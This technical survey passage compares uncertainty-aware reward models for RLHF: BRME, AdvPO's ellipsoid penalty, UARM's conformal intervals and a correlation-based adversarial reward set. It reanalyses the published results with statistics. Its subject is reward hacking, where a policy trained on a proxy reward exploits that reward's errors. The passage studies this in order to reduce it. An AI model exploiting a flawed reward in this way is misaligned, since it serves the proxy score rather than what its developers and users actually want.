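*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the standard deviations directly. When BRME was trained on data with different shares of the labels reversed, its standard deviations did not track that share. They were also about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which differed from the training data. An ordinary ensemble of five models failed both tests too. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method that passed both, but their result for BRME is what we would expect from its loss function.

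BRME uses the standard deviation σ only to choose which head supplies the nominal reward, so an uninformative σ would mainly affect that reward. If all five σ values are close to zero, the choice of head is nearly arbitrary. The minimum doesn't use σ. The main experiment could therefore overstate the method's advantage, since the λ = 1 baseline relies entirely on the nominal reward.

### A problem with eight prompts and eight responses

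Before training a language model, Yan and colleagues tried the weighted objective on a toy problem. It has eight numbered prompts and eight numbered responses, and the right response to each prompt is the one with the same number. For each prompt, a perfect annotator compares the right response with two randomly chosen wrong ones. The resulting 16 comparisons leave 40 of the 64 prompt-response pairs without data.

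A reward model trained on these comparisons was far from correct, and so was the policy that PPO trained on it. The researchers then trained three more reward models with different random seeds and used them as the uncertainty set, with λ = 0.4. With these, PPO found the optimal policy.

The toy problem is close to ideal for an uncertainty set because the labels contain no errors and the only difficulty is missing data. Each reward model fills the 40 gaps partly by chance, so separately trained models are unlikely to overrate the same wrong response. BRME's heads are much less independent, because they share a network and copy one model's scores. The result therefore supports the objective more than it supports BRME. The paper also shows only one run of each method.

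### Training Llama-3-8B at six values of λ

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both the starting policy and the base of the reward models. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with about 170,000 entries, and UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with feedback from GPT-4. For PPO, the researchers added about 129,000 prompts from an internal collection, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs exactly.

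They tested the policy trained at each λ on 16 benchmarks after 200 and 800 steps. Yan and colleagues report these average gains over standard RLHF:

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| After 200 steps | 0.99% | 1.40% |
| After 800 steps | 2.42% | 2.03% |

These figures can be reproduced, to within rounding, by taking the difference from standard RLHF on each benchmark, dividing it by the starting model's score, and averaging over every benchmark except EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Measured in percentage points instead, the gains after 800 steps are about 1.1 and 0.9.

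A large part of the average comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It contributes 40% of the 800-step gain at λ = 0.4 and 49% at λ = 0.6. The table shows its scores after 800 steps next to those for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.20 | 35.71 | 35.71 | 36.24 | 36.39 | 33.89 | 31.46 |
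| MMLU | 63.81 | 63.59 | 63.56 | 63.52 | 63.52 | 63.82 | 63.59 |

On GSM8K, standard RLHF made the model worse, while every setting that included the minimum improved it. This is the paper's clearest sign that the method protects against a misleading reward.

Yan and colleagues report that the MMLU score fell by 0.22 points under standard RLHF and by 0.29 points at both recommended settings, λ = 0.4 and 0.6. These results contradict their claim that those settings also limit the loss on MMLU. All the changes are tiny, so a fair reading is that λ made no visible difference.

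The pure worst case (λ = 0) did nearly as well as the mixtures. The same calculation gives it an average gain of 2.23% after 800 steps, between the gains for λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. It scored higher than standard RLHF on 15 benchmarks and tied on MMLU. Compared with λ = 0.4, it scored higher on seven benchmarks, lower on seven and the same on two.

The mixtures had a clearer advantage after 200 steps, when the gain at λ = 0 was only 0.39%. The paper justifies the weighted objective by arguing that a pure worst case gives mediocre results. Only the early scores fit this argument. The later ones suggest that including the minimum matters more than its exact weight, although the gain was smaller (1.30%) at λ = 0.8.

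The paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. According to the paper, GSM8K has 1,000 problems. If the scores at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1 were independent, the 95% interval for their 4.9-point difference would be about ±4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

On EQ-Bench, the starting model scores 61.7 in the 200-step results and 64.9 in the 800-step results, though its score should be the same in both. This unexplained 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.9-point advantage of λ = 0.4 over standard RLHF on the same benchmark.

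### Over-scoring and under-scoring

Yan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that rewards above the true reward (over-scoring) do more harm than rewards below it (under-scoring). To test this, they trained one policy on the highest of the five heads' scores and another on the lowest, for 1,000 steps each.

According to both the text and the table, the minimum did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The maximum won on MMLU, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and on one of three rounds of a logical inference test, and the remaining benchmark was a tie. The table lists only the winners, so we can't tell how large the differences were. Training on the minimum was sometimes slower at first, then improved steadily, while training on the maximum eventually made the policy worse.

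If the benchmarks were independent and the two policies equally good, one of them would win at least 12 of the 15 decided comparisons about 4% of the time. But the benchmarks are not independent, because seven of the 16 rows come from three test collections and a single unlucky training run could affect them all.

Under-scoring alone can't be the explanation, because lowering every reward for a prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged. The effect depends on which responses lose the most. If two heads score a response m + d and m − d, their minimum is d below the average and their maximum is d above it. The maximum therefore gives a bonus to responses on which the heads disagree, and a careful developer would want to avoid those responses.

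The mean is the more useful comparison because it neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement. In Yan and colleagues' runs, it performed between the minimum and the maximum and tended to decline after 800 steps. The mixture with λ = 0.6 beat the mean on most of the benchmarks where PPO had a significant effect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' PPO runs with separately pretrained models, the mean did better than a cautious rule, so the ranking may depend on the ensemble.

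Yan and colleagues hypothesize that caution does little harm when most prompts have several good answers, but they say this explanation needs more testing.

### Training on random rewards

A reward model might give nearly random scores to very unfamiliar responses. To imitate this extreme case, the researchers replaced each head's score with a draw from a standard normal distribution and ran PPO for 200 steps. They compared a single random reward, the minimum of the heads' random rewards, and a control in which every reward was zero. Performance fell on nearly all benchmarks. The drop was largest with the single random reward, smaller with the minimum, and smallest with the zero reward.

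The paper includes a short proof that a constant reward should not train the policy. If the value network predicts that reward accurately, no response scores better than predicted, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. In practice, the value network is inaccurate at the start, which may be why the control declined too. The KL penalty should eventually pull the policy back towards the reference policy.

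Taking the minimum brings random rewards closer to a constant. The lowest of five independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw. This helps explain the order of the results, but by the same reasoning the mean should be even safer, because the mean of five draws has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Yan and colleagues did not report a run with averaged random rewards.

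The experiment is a useful control. Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve after training on random rewards, which makes gains on those models hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse in this experiment, so its improvement in the main experiment probably depended on information in the reward.

Narrower rewards may also make training slower. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) describes a proof by Razin and colleagues that training is faster when rewards vary more across the initial policy's responses. It also describes experiments in which lower variance slowed GRPO. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), either low variance or low accuracy could make RLHF less successful.

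Slower training, which a developer could match by stopping earlier, probably doesn't fully explain why the minimum helped. Standard RLHF scored 33.2% on GSM8K after 200 steps, no better than before training, while λ = 0 reached 35.7% after 800 steps. But standard RLHF might have peaked between the two checkpoints, and the paper doesn't report the KL divergences that would show how far each policy had moved.

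### What the benchmarks measure

Yan and colleagues trained the reward models to recognize helpful and harmless responses, but most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or arithmetic. The experiment used neither human comparisons of the trained policies' responses nor a gold reward model. A policy could keep its score on multiple-choice questions while its answers became longer, more repetitive or more evasive. The results therefore show that the method preserved or slightly improved the model's abilities, but they are only indirect evidence that it reduced reward hacking.

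The researchers tested the reward model on human preferences. BRME's nominal reward ranked 75.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary single-head model trained on the same data. The advantage was 1.8 points on mathematics and 0.4 on comprehension. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs. If the two models' errors were independent, it would take about 12,000 pairs to clearly distinguish the overall 1.1-point difference from chance.

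Yan and colleagues also report that BRME's rewards are spread more widely than an ordinary model's, and they take this as a sign of better coverage. But their plots show how combined rewards vary between responses, whereas the width of an uncertainty set depends on how much the heads disagree about the same response. A wide set may also still exclude the true reward.

### A later comparison by another group

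Sun and colleagues included BRME in their 2025 comparison of reward models, which is the closest thing to an independent replication available. They trained the reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public datasets and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. Before PPO, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons. The first column of results below gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

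| Reward | RewardBench accuracy | Highest win rate | Step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five separate models, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five separate models, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| BRME | 81.4% | 40.7% | 832 |
| Sun and colleagues' own method | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

BRME was less accurate than the single model, the opposite of Yan and colleagues' result. It scored highest of all the methods on RewardBench's hard chat questions but almost 6 points below the single model on the ordinary ones. In PPO, it delayed the decline by about 200 steps, but its best policy had a win rate 8.4 points lower than that of the single model's best policy.

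The minimum over five separately trained models did much better than BRME, which suggests that BRME's weakness comes from how its heads learn, not from taking a minimum. The evidence is limited because Sun and colleagues had an interest in their own method, reported no error bars since repeated runs were too expensive, and did not state which λ they used for BRME.

Results for a reward model with a Gaussian output also give little reason to rely on predicted variances alone. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), such a model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in best-of-n selection, but when it was used for PPO, the policy's gold score fell quickly. That experiment did not use several heads or take the minimum of their rewards.

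### Limitations and reward models from different families

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent reward hacking on prompts where all the heads make similar errors. They conclude that better reward models and better PPO data will probably matter most for long-term success. Similarly, *RewardUQ* found that the reward model's size and the network it was initialized from had the most effect on performance in its experiments.

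As a next step, Yan and colleagues propose building the uncertainty set from reward models with different base models and training data. Of the five such models they compared, the smallest, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, ranked 78.9% of pairs correctly, and the largest, based on Baichuan 2 with 177 billion, ranked 95.0%. This 16.1-point difference is far larger than the 1.1 points that BRME gained over an ordinary reward model.

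The five models' scores were on different scales, with averages from −1.0 to 6.7, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score on HH-RLHF and divided by its standard deviation. This aligns the models' overall levels but doesn't remove the arbitrary constant in each model's scores at each prompt. One model could therefore still determine the minimum on a prompt just because its constant there is low. The researchers did not test the combined models in PPO because it would have taken too much compute.

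## Building the set from statistical confidence bounds

Yan and colleagues did not have the resources to run their five large reward models together in PPO. Confidence bounds avoid this problem because they need only one reward model. The developer calculates how much evidence the comparisons contain about each feature of a response, then builds an uncertainty set in which the reward can vary most along the features with the least evidence.

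### Ellipsoids around a linear reward

The theory is simplest for a linear reward. Let e(x,y) be a list of d numbers, called features, that describe a response, and let φ be a list of d weights. The reward φᵀe(x,y) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The features are known and fixed, so the developer only has to estimate the weights. The maximum-likelihood estimate is φ̂.

A comparison carries information only about features on which the two responses differ. Let v be the difference between their features. The matrix

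M = εI + sum over all comparisons of v·vᵀ

records how much evidence there is about each combination of features. The small term εI on the diagonal keeps M invertible. The uncertainty set contains every φ for which

‖φ − φ̂‖_M ≤ b, where ‖z‖_M = √(zᵀMz)

This is an ellipsoid centred on φ̂, narrow in directions with many informative comparisons and wide in directions with few. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a limit on the error for any one response:

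|φᵀe − φ̂ᵀe| ≤ ‖φ − φ̂‖_M · √(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≤ b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

Suppose the only features are detail and humour. The responses differ by one unit of detail in 100 comparisons and by one unit of humour in 4 others. Ignoring ε, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With b = 2, the weight on detail can be wrong by up to 2/√100 = 0.2 and the weight on humour by up to 2/√4 = 1.

The same weights apply to every response, so the set is not rectangular, and the choice between a function-level and a per-response minimum matters.

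Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derived a radius for which the ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. Rewritten for M, it is

b = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + εB²)

Here C is a constant, B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest possible difference in reward. When one response is far better, labellers nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. Raising the largest possible difference from three points to six lowers γ from 0.045 to 0.0025 and makes the radius about 18 times as large.

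### When the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues compared two policies based on the estimate φ̂. The plain policy maximises the reward under φ̂, while the pessimistic one maximises the lowest average reward under any φ in the ellipsoid, which is a function-level minimum.

The plain policy can fail no matter how much data there is. For example, thousands of comparisons might show that response A is slightly better than B, while a third response, C, has appeared in only one comparison and happened to win. The maximum-likelihood estimate then gives C the highest reward that the limits on φ allow. More comparisons between A and B don't correct this, so the plain policy keeps choosing C. The pessimistic policy subtracts a large penalty from C's estimated reward because that estimate is so uncertain, and it chooses A.

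Zhu and colleagues prove the point with a problem that has four possible responses. On average, the plain policy's reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible for any number of comparisons n above one, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running 100 repetitions at each size, and the results agreed with the proof.

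The general guarantee has a short proof. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) its lowest average reward in the ellipsoid. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic one. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The second bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The third cannot be positive if the true weights are in the ellipsoid. That leaves the first bracket, which is at most 2b · √(ēᵀM⁻¹ē), where ē is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses.

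The coverage condition requires this last quantity to be small. The comparisons must be informative about the features of good responses but can leave bad responses almost unexplored. If the best policy writes in a style labellers never saw, the bound is too large to be useful. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π\*, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as every policy the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

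The free constant at each prompt is a problem here too. In one of the paper's examples, two responses to a prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so each response's uncertainty grows without limit as ε approaches zero, even though the first feature cannot affect the choice between them. Subtracting a reference vector from all the features solves this. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second feature remains, and the comparisons give information about its weight. The researchers suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

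### AdvPO: an ellipsoid for a language model's reward

A reward model's output layer is linear, although the model as a whole is far from linear. The layer's input is an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers representing the prompt and response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses the embedding as e(x,y) and the output weights as φ in a method called AdvPO.

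The extra computation is small. LLaMA-7B, the base of their reward model, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so M⁻¹ has 16.8 million entries, compared with about 7 billion weights in the network. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, before policy training.

AdvPO also needs a reference response y_ref for each prompt, such as the one a labeller preferred. It looks for the policy that maximises

min over φ in the ellipsoid of { E[φᵀe(x,y)] − E[φᵀe(x,y_ref)] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

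Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The quantity in braces is then φᵀg. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its minimum is φ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), and the adversary reaches it by choosing

φ_adv = φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

This formula replaces a search over reward functions. PPO trains on the reward φ_advᵀe(x,y), and the adversary's weights change as the policy moves.

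In the example with detail and humour, suppose both estimated weights are 1 and the policy's responses have one more unit of each feature than the references, so g = (1, 1). With b = 2, the adversary's weights are 0.96 for detail and 0.02 for humour. Training still rewards detail, which is well supported by the data, but almost stops rewarding humour.

The reference responses serve the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' reference vector. A policy whose responses match the references on average has g = 0, so its worst-case score is zero apart from the KL penalty. Moving the policy towards the references therefore reduces the uncertainty penalty.

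Zhang and colleagues argue that this steers the policy in a good direction if the references have a positive average true reward. But comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so "positive" has no fixed meaning. In practice, the references need to be better than what the policy would otherwise write.

### Why the penalty is smaller than a per-response penalty

A developer could use the same matrix to penalize each response separately. Let u be the response's embedding minus the reference's. This method subtracts b · √(uᵀM⁻¹u) from each reward. The square root is a norm of u, so the policy's average penalty is b times the average norm. AdvPO first averages u, which gives g, and then takes the norm. By the triangle inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average per-response penalty.

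Penalizing each response separately can give a much larger penalty than penalizing their average. Suppose half the policy's responses have u = (1, 1) and the other half have u = (1, −1). All of them are more detailed than the references, but the first half are funnier and the second half more serious. Each response has a penalty of 2 × √(1/100 + 1/4) = 1.02, while their average, (1, 0), has a penalty of only 0.2. A reward function that overrates humor must underrate seriousness by the same amount, so these errors cancel in the average.

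When all the responses move in the same direction, as when a policy makes every answer longer, the two penalties are equal. AdvPO therefore still penalizes the kind of drift that often accompanies overoptimization. But like any function-level minimum, it protects only the average across prompts.

This inequality shows only that AdvPO is less pessimistic than per-response penalties. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that AdvPO improves the policy more, but whether less pessimism gives a better policy depends on how wrong the reward is, and finding out requires an experiment.

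The penalty also differs in size from the default of Hahami and colleagues, which subtracts each response's variance divided by 2β. Doubling a response's uncertainty doubles a confidence-bound penalty but quadruples a variance penalty. The strength of a confidence-bound penalty depends on b, which reflects how sure the developer wants to be that the set contains the true reward, and does not depend on β.

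### Where the guarantee stops

The theoretical radius is much too large for a real reward model. With 4,096 features, 170,000 comparisons and rewards that differ by at most three points, b is about 1,400 even if C = 1 and ε is close to zero. For a typical training pair, √(vᵀM⁻¹v) is about 0.16, so the bound allows an error of around 220 points in a difference that cannot exceed three. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat b as a setting to tune and try values of b² from 1 to 15. With a radius chosen this way, the ellipsoid no longer has a known probability of containing the true reward.

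The linear approximation leaves a second gap. The proof for AdvPO assumes an infinitely wide network, whose features barely change during training. Under this assumption, the true reward equals φ\*ᵀe(x,y), where φ\* is the best set of output weights, plus a remainder that reflects how much the features would still have to change. Zhang and colleagues bound the remainder by a constant and then drop it, because a constant does not affect which responses look more uncertain. But the remainder itself can vary between responses, so a set that leaves it out may exclude the true reward.

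For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues found an error term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as comparisons accumulate. They list slowly changing features as an open problem. Their guarantee applies to a policy that always picks the best-looking response, which differs from a policy trained by PPO with a KL penalty.

AdvPO also departs from the theory by building M from the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences between them. Suppose labellers see 100 pairs of responses whose features for length and accuracy are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both responses in each pair have the same length, so the choices contain no information about the reward for length. With ε = 1, a matrix built from differences keeps the uncertainty about one extra unit of length at b, however many such pairs there are. AdvPO's matrix reduces it to about 0.1b because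 it counts 200 responses of that length. AdvPO's uncertainty therefore measures how similar a response is to the labelled ones, which is only loosely related to how well the comparisons determine its reward.

No choice of matrix can make up for features that the embedding lacks. If a response with the correct date and one with a wrong date have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same uncertainty. Changing the matrix also can't correct biased labels, because more comparisons only shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong weights.

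*RewardUQ* compared a linear confidence bound built from feature differences with three other methods. The bound scored best in most settings on a metric that credits confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. However, the results depended heavily on the features. Methods that keep the embeddings fixed did well only when the network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. The comparison did not include policy training.

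### What the AdvPO experiments found

The AdvPO experiments date from 2024 and used the first generation of LLaMA models. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They first ran a test in which the true reward was known. A 13-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on the resulting data. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke overoptimization.

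Every 10 steps, they compared the gap between proxy and gold rewards with three estimates of the proxy's uncertainty: the confidence bound, and the disagreement among three reward models with either 7 billion or 3 billion parameters each. The confidence bound rose with the gap on both datasets. The 3-billion-parameter ensemble tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, and using five of these models did no better than using three. They included the 7-billion-parameter ensemble for completeness, since it takes far more compute. The paper shows these relationships in plots but doesn't report correlation coefficients.

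The test has a weakness because the proxy's error grows during training, so any quantity that also grows, such as distance from the starting policy, will correlate with it. For a penalty to work, the uncertainty should also be higher for overrated responses than for others at the same point in training. The difficulty appeared on TL;DR with a Gaussian process, another method based on the embeddings, whose uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

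Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets. With AdvPO, the policy stayed closer to its starting point and kept a high gold reward.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained reward models on human preferences and set β to 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If its verdicts disagreed or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, out of 200 for HH and 100 for TL;DR. The rest were ties.

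| AdvPO's opponent | HH, won | HH, lost | TL;DR, won | TL;DR, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| Per-response penalty, three 3B reward models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| Per-response penalty, low-rank adapter ensemble | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
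| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with, but some of the margins could be due to chance. Its 11-point lead over PPO on HH has a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points. The 57-point lead on TL;DR is much larger than chance would explain.

Much of the TL;DR result seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16, with an interval of about −3 to 35. AdvPO also beat its own version without references by 57 points, the same margin as over plain PPO. This indirect evidence suggests that the ellipsoid gave no visible benefit on TL;DR without references. Zhang and colleagues note that reference quality matters and attribute the smaller gains on HH to its more variable references.

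With a single reward function, subtracting the reference's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is odd that references should help ordinary PPO. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, perhaps because the rewards vary less from prompt to prompt.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether less pessimism is better. The most direct test would compare the per-response penalty with AdvPO without references, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Both methods lost to full AdvPO. The per-response penalty lost by less on TL;DR (37 points, versus 57 for AdvPO without references) and by more on HH (11.5 points versus 6).

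The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which could have been overoptimized. For AdvPO, they chose one with a high validation reward whose uncertainty was not steadily rising. Choosing the PPO checkpoint by the same rule would show how much of the gain came from training on the adversary's reward.

### Conformal intervals for the reward

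Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from a predictor's errors on held-out examples, so it doesn't need a linear model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies it to reward models in a method called UARM.

UARM's reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. For each response, it predicts several quantiles of the rating's distribution. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below nine times out of ten. For this quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is a point too low nine times as much as one that is a point too high. UARM uses the median as the reward.

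Suppose the quantiles divide the range of ratings into 20 bins, each with a predicted probability of 5%. Calibration then takes three steps:

1. For each held-out response, find how many adjacent bins are needed to cover its actual rating, always using the narrowest run of bins of a given length.
2. Sort these counts. For 90% coverage with 99 held-out responses, take the 90th smallest.
3. Give every new response an interval made of the narrowest run with that many bins.

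If the predicted quantiles are accurate, the count will be about 18. An overconfident model needs more bins, which widens all its intervals.

The guarantee assumes that the new response comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, so its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The count is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and when it is, the interval covers the rating. The proof also requires that a longer run of bins always contains the shorter ones, which holds if the distribution of ratings has a single peak. This could fail if the ratings come from two groups with opposing tastes.

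Coverage of 90% is an average over responses, so it could be 99% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every kind of response as the data grow, but only if the predicted quantiles also become accurate.

The intervals also cover ratings, which may differ from the true reward. Any bias the raters share carries over into the intervals, and if raters disagree about a response, its interval stays wide even when the response's average rating is known precisely.

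### Reweighting GRPO with the intervals

Pan and colleagues use the interval widths to weight each response in GRPO. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer receives a reward of 8, and a padded answer full of bold type and buzzwords receives 20. The mean reward in the group of four responses is 9. After normalisation, the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

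UARM treats each interval's width as a sign of noise in that response's reward. It calculates

- noise varianceᵢ = (interval widthᵢ / 1.645)², for 90% intervals
- signal variance S = the group's reward variance minus the average noise variance, with a tiny positive number as the floor
- advantageᵢ = S/(S + noise varianceᵢ) · (rewardᵢ − group mean)/√S

The first fraction is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a wide one. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers have a noise variance of 1 each. Subtracting the average noise variance of 25.75 from the group's variance of about 43.9 gives S ≈ 18.2. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40.

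The good answer's advantage, however, falls from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the ordinary group mean of 9, which the padded answer has inflated. Weighting the mean by the same reliability fractions would lower it to about 6.1 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

The noise formula also appears to overstate the noise. A 90% interval for a Gaussian variable is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. If the average noise variance exceeds the group's variance, S drops to its floor and the group has almost no effect on training.

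UARM shrinks an uncertain response's advantage towards zero whether the advantage is positive or negative. Training therefore discourages an uncertain response with a low reward less than it otherwise would, so UARM is not a worst-case method. A pessimistic developer could instead train on the lower end of each interval, which would take the minimum reward separately for each response.

The published results concern prediction only. Pan and colleagues had each method select the half of the test responses it was most certain about, then measured how well its rewards predicted their ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the rewards explain:

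| Dataset | Random half | Ensemble | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM scored slightly better than the best earlier method on all three datasets. The measure combines reward accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it does not show which improved. The paper also does not report how often the 90% intervals contained the rating. The abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no GRPO training run and leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

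### Coverage as the policy changes

The conformal guarantee requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones. Policy training breaks this condition in the worst way, by shifting the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose 90% of intervals cover the rating at the start, and in 5% of cases the rating lies below the interval because the model has overrated the response. If the model overrates these responses by 0.3 points, the closed-form solution at β = 0.1 makes them exp(3) ≈ 20 times more likely relative to the rest. They then make up about half of the policy's output, and coverage falls from 90% to about 46%. This drop can't be detected from the interval widths, because the intervals haven't changed.

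An ellipsoid has some advantage here because its width grows as embeddings move into directions that the data do not cover, whereas a quantile model's intervals on unfamiliar text depend on how the network extrapolates. But the ellipsoid's width does not reflect a shift that the embedding does not capture.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make their intervals unreliable, and propose recalibrating during training. This requires fresh ratings of the current policy's responses. About 200 ratings would be enough to estimate a coverage rate near 90% to within four percentage points, but the developer would have to collect a new sample each time the policy changed substantially.

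## Letting an adversary choose the reward function

A developer can avoid recalibrating intervals during training by defining the uncertainty set as all reward functions that meet a condition. An optimizer then searches the set for the function under which the current policy does worst. AdvPO does this with its ellipsoid, which requires a linear reward, but other conditions don't.

### A known correlation with the proxy

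*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the developer knows how closely the proxy follows the true reward on the reference policy's responses. This condition does not depend on the trained policy's responses, so it stays true however far training moves the policy.

Take a single prompt. Let R̃ be the proxy reward after subtracting its average over the reference policy's responses and dividing by its standard deviation. The set contains every reward function R that also has mean 0 and variance 1 on those responses and whose correlation with R̃ is ρ. Any such function can be written as

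R = ρR̃ + √(1−ρ²) · U

where U has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with R̃. The adversary is free to choose U.

Let m = E_π[R̃] be the policy's average proxy reward, and let L(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The policy's average of any function equals the reference policy's average of L times that function. Write L = 1 + mR̃ + L′, which makes L′ the part of the policy's change that the proxy doesn't explain. U has mean 0 and no correlation with R̃, so only L′ contributes to its average:

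E_π[R] = ρm + √(1−ρ²) · E_ref[L′U]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is at least −√(E_ref[L′²]). The adversary reaches this value by making U proportional to −L′. The χ² divergence between the two policies is χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[L²] − 1, and subtracting the part explained by the proxy gives E_ref[L′²] = χ² − m². The worst case is therefore

ρ · E_π[R̃] − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ²(π‖π_ref) − E_π[R̃]²)

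Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. They allow any fixed mean and standard deviation for R, which rescales the result but doesn't change which policy is best. The reference policy scores 0, so the formula is a lower bound on the improvement over it, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces four responses equally often and ρ = 0.6. The last row shows the adversary's reward function against a policy that always produces response D.

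| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward R̃ | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Worst reward if the policy always answers D | −1.39 | 0.02 | 1.44 | −0.07 |

Always answering D has a worst case of −0.07, slightly below the reference policy. The best policy answers B, C and D with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and guarantees an improvement of 0.45. Its probabilities are π_ref · (1 + cR̃) with c = 0.745, so L′ is zero and the adversary cannot lower the policy's average, which is exactly ρc under every reward function in the set.

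The best policy therefore scales each response's probability linearly with its proxy reward, down to a minimum of zero, whereas a KL penalty makes the scaling exponential.

### Why rare responses can get very low rewards

The conditions on the mean, variance and correlation weight each response by its probability under the reference policy, so an extreme reward for a rare response barely affects them. At ρ = 0.6, the proxy leaves a variance of 0.64 unexplained. A response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 can therefore have a reward of about −80, which adds 0.64 to the variance.

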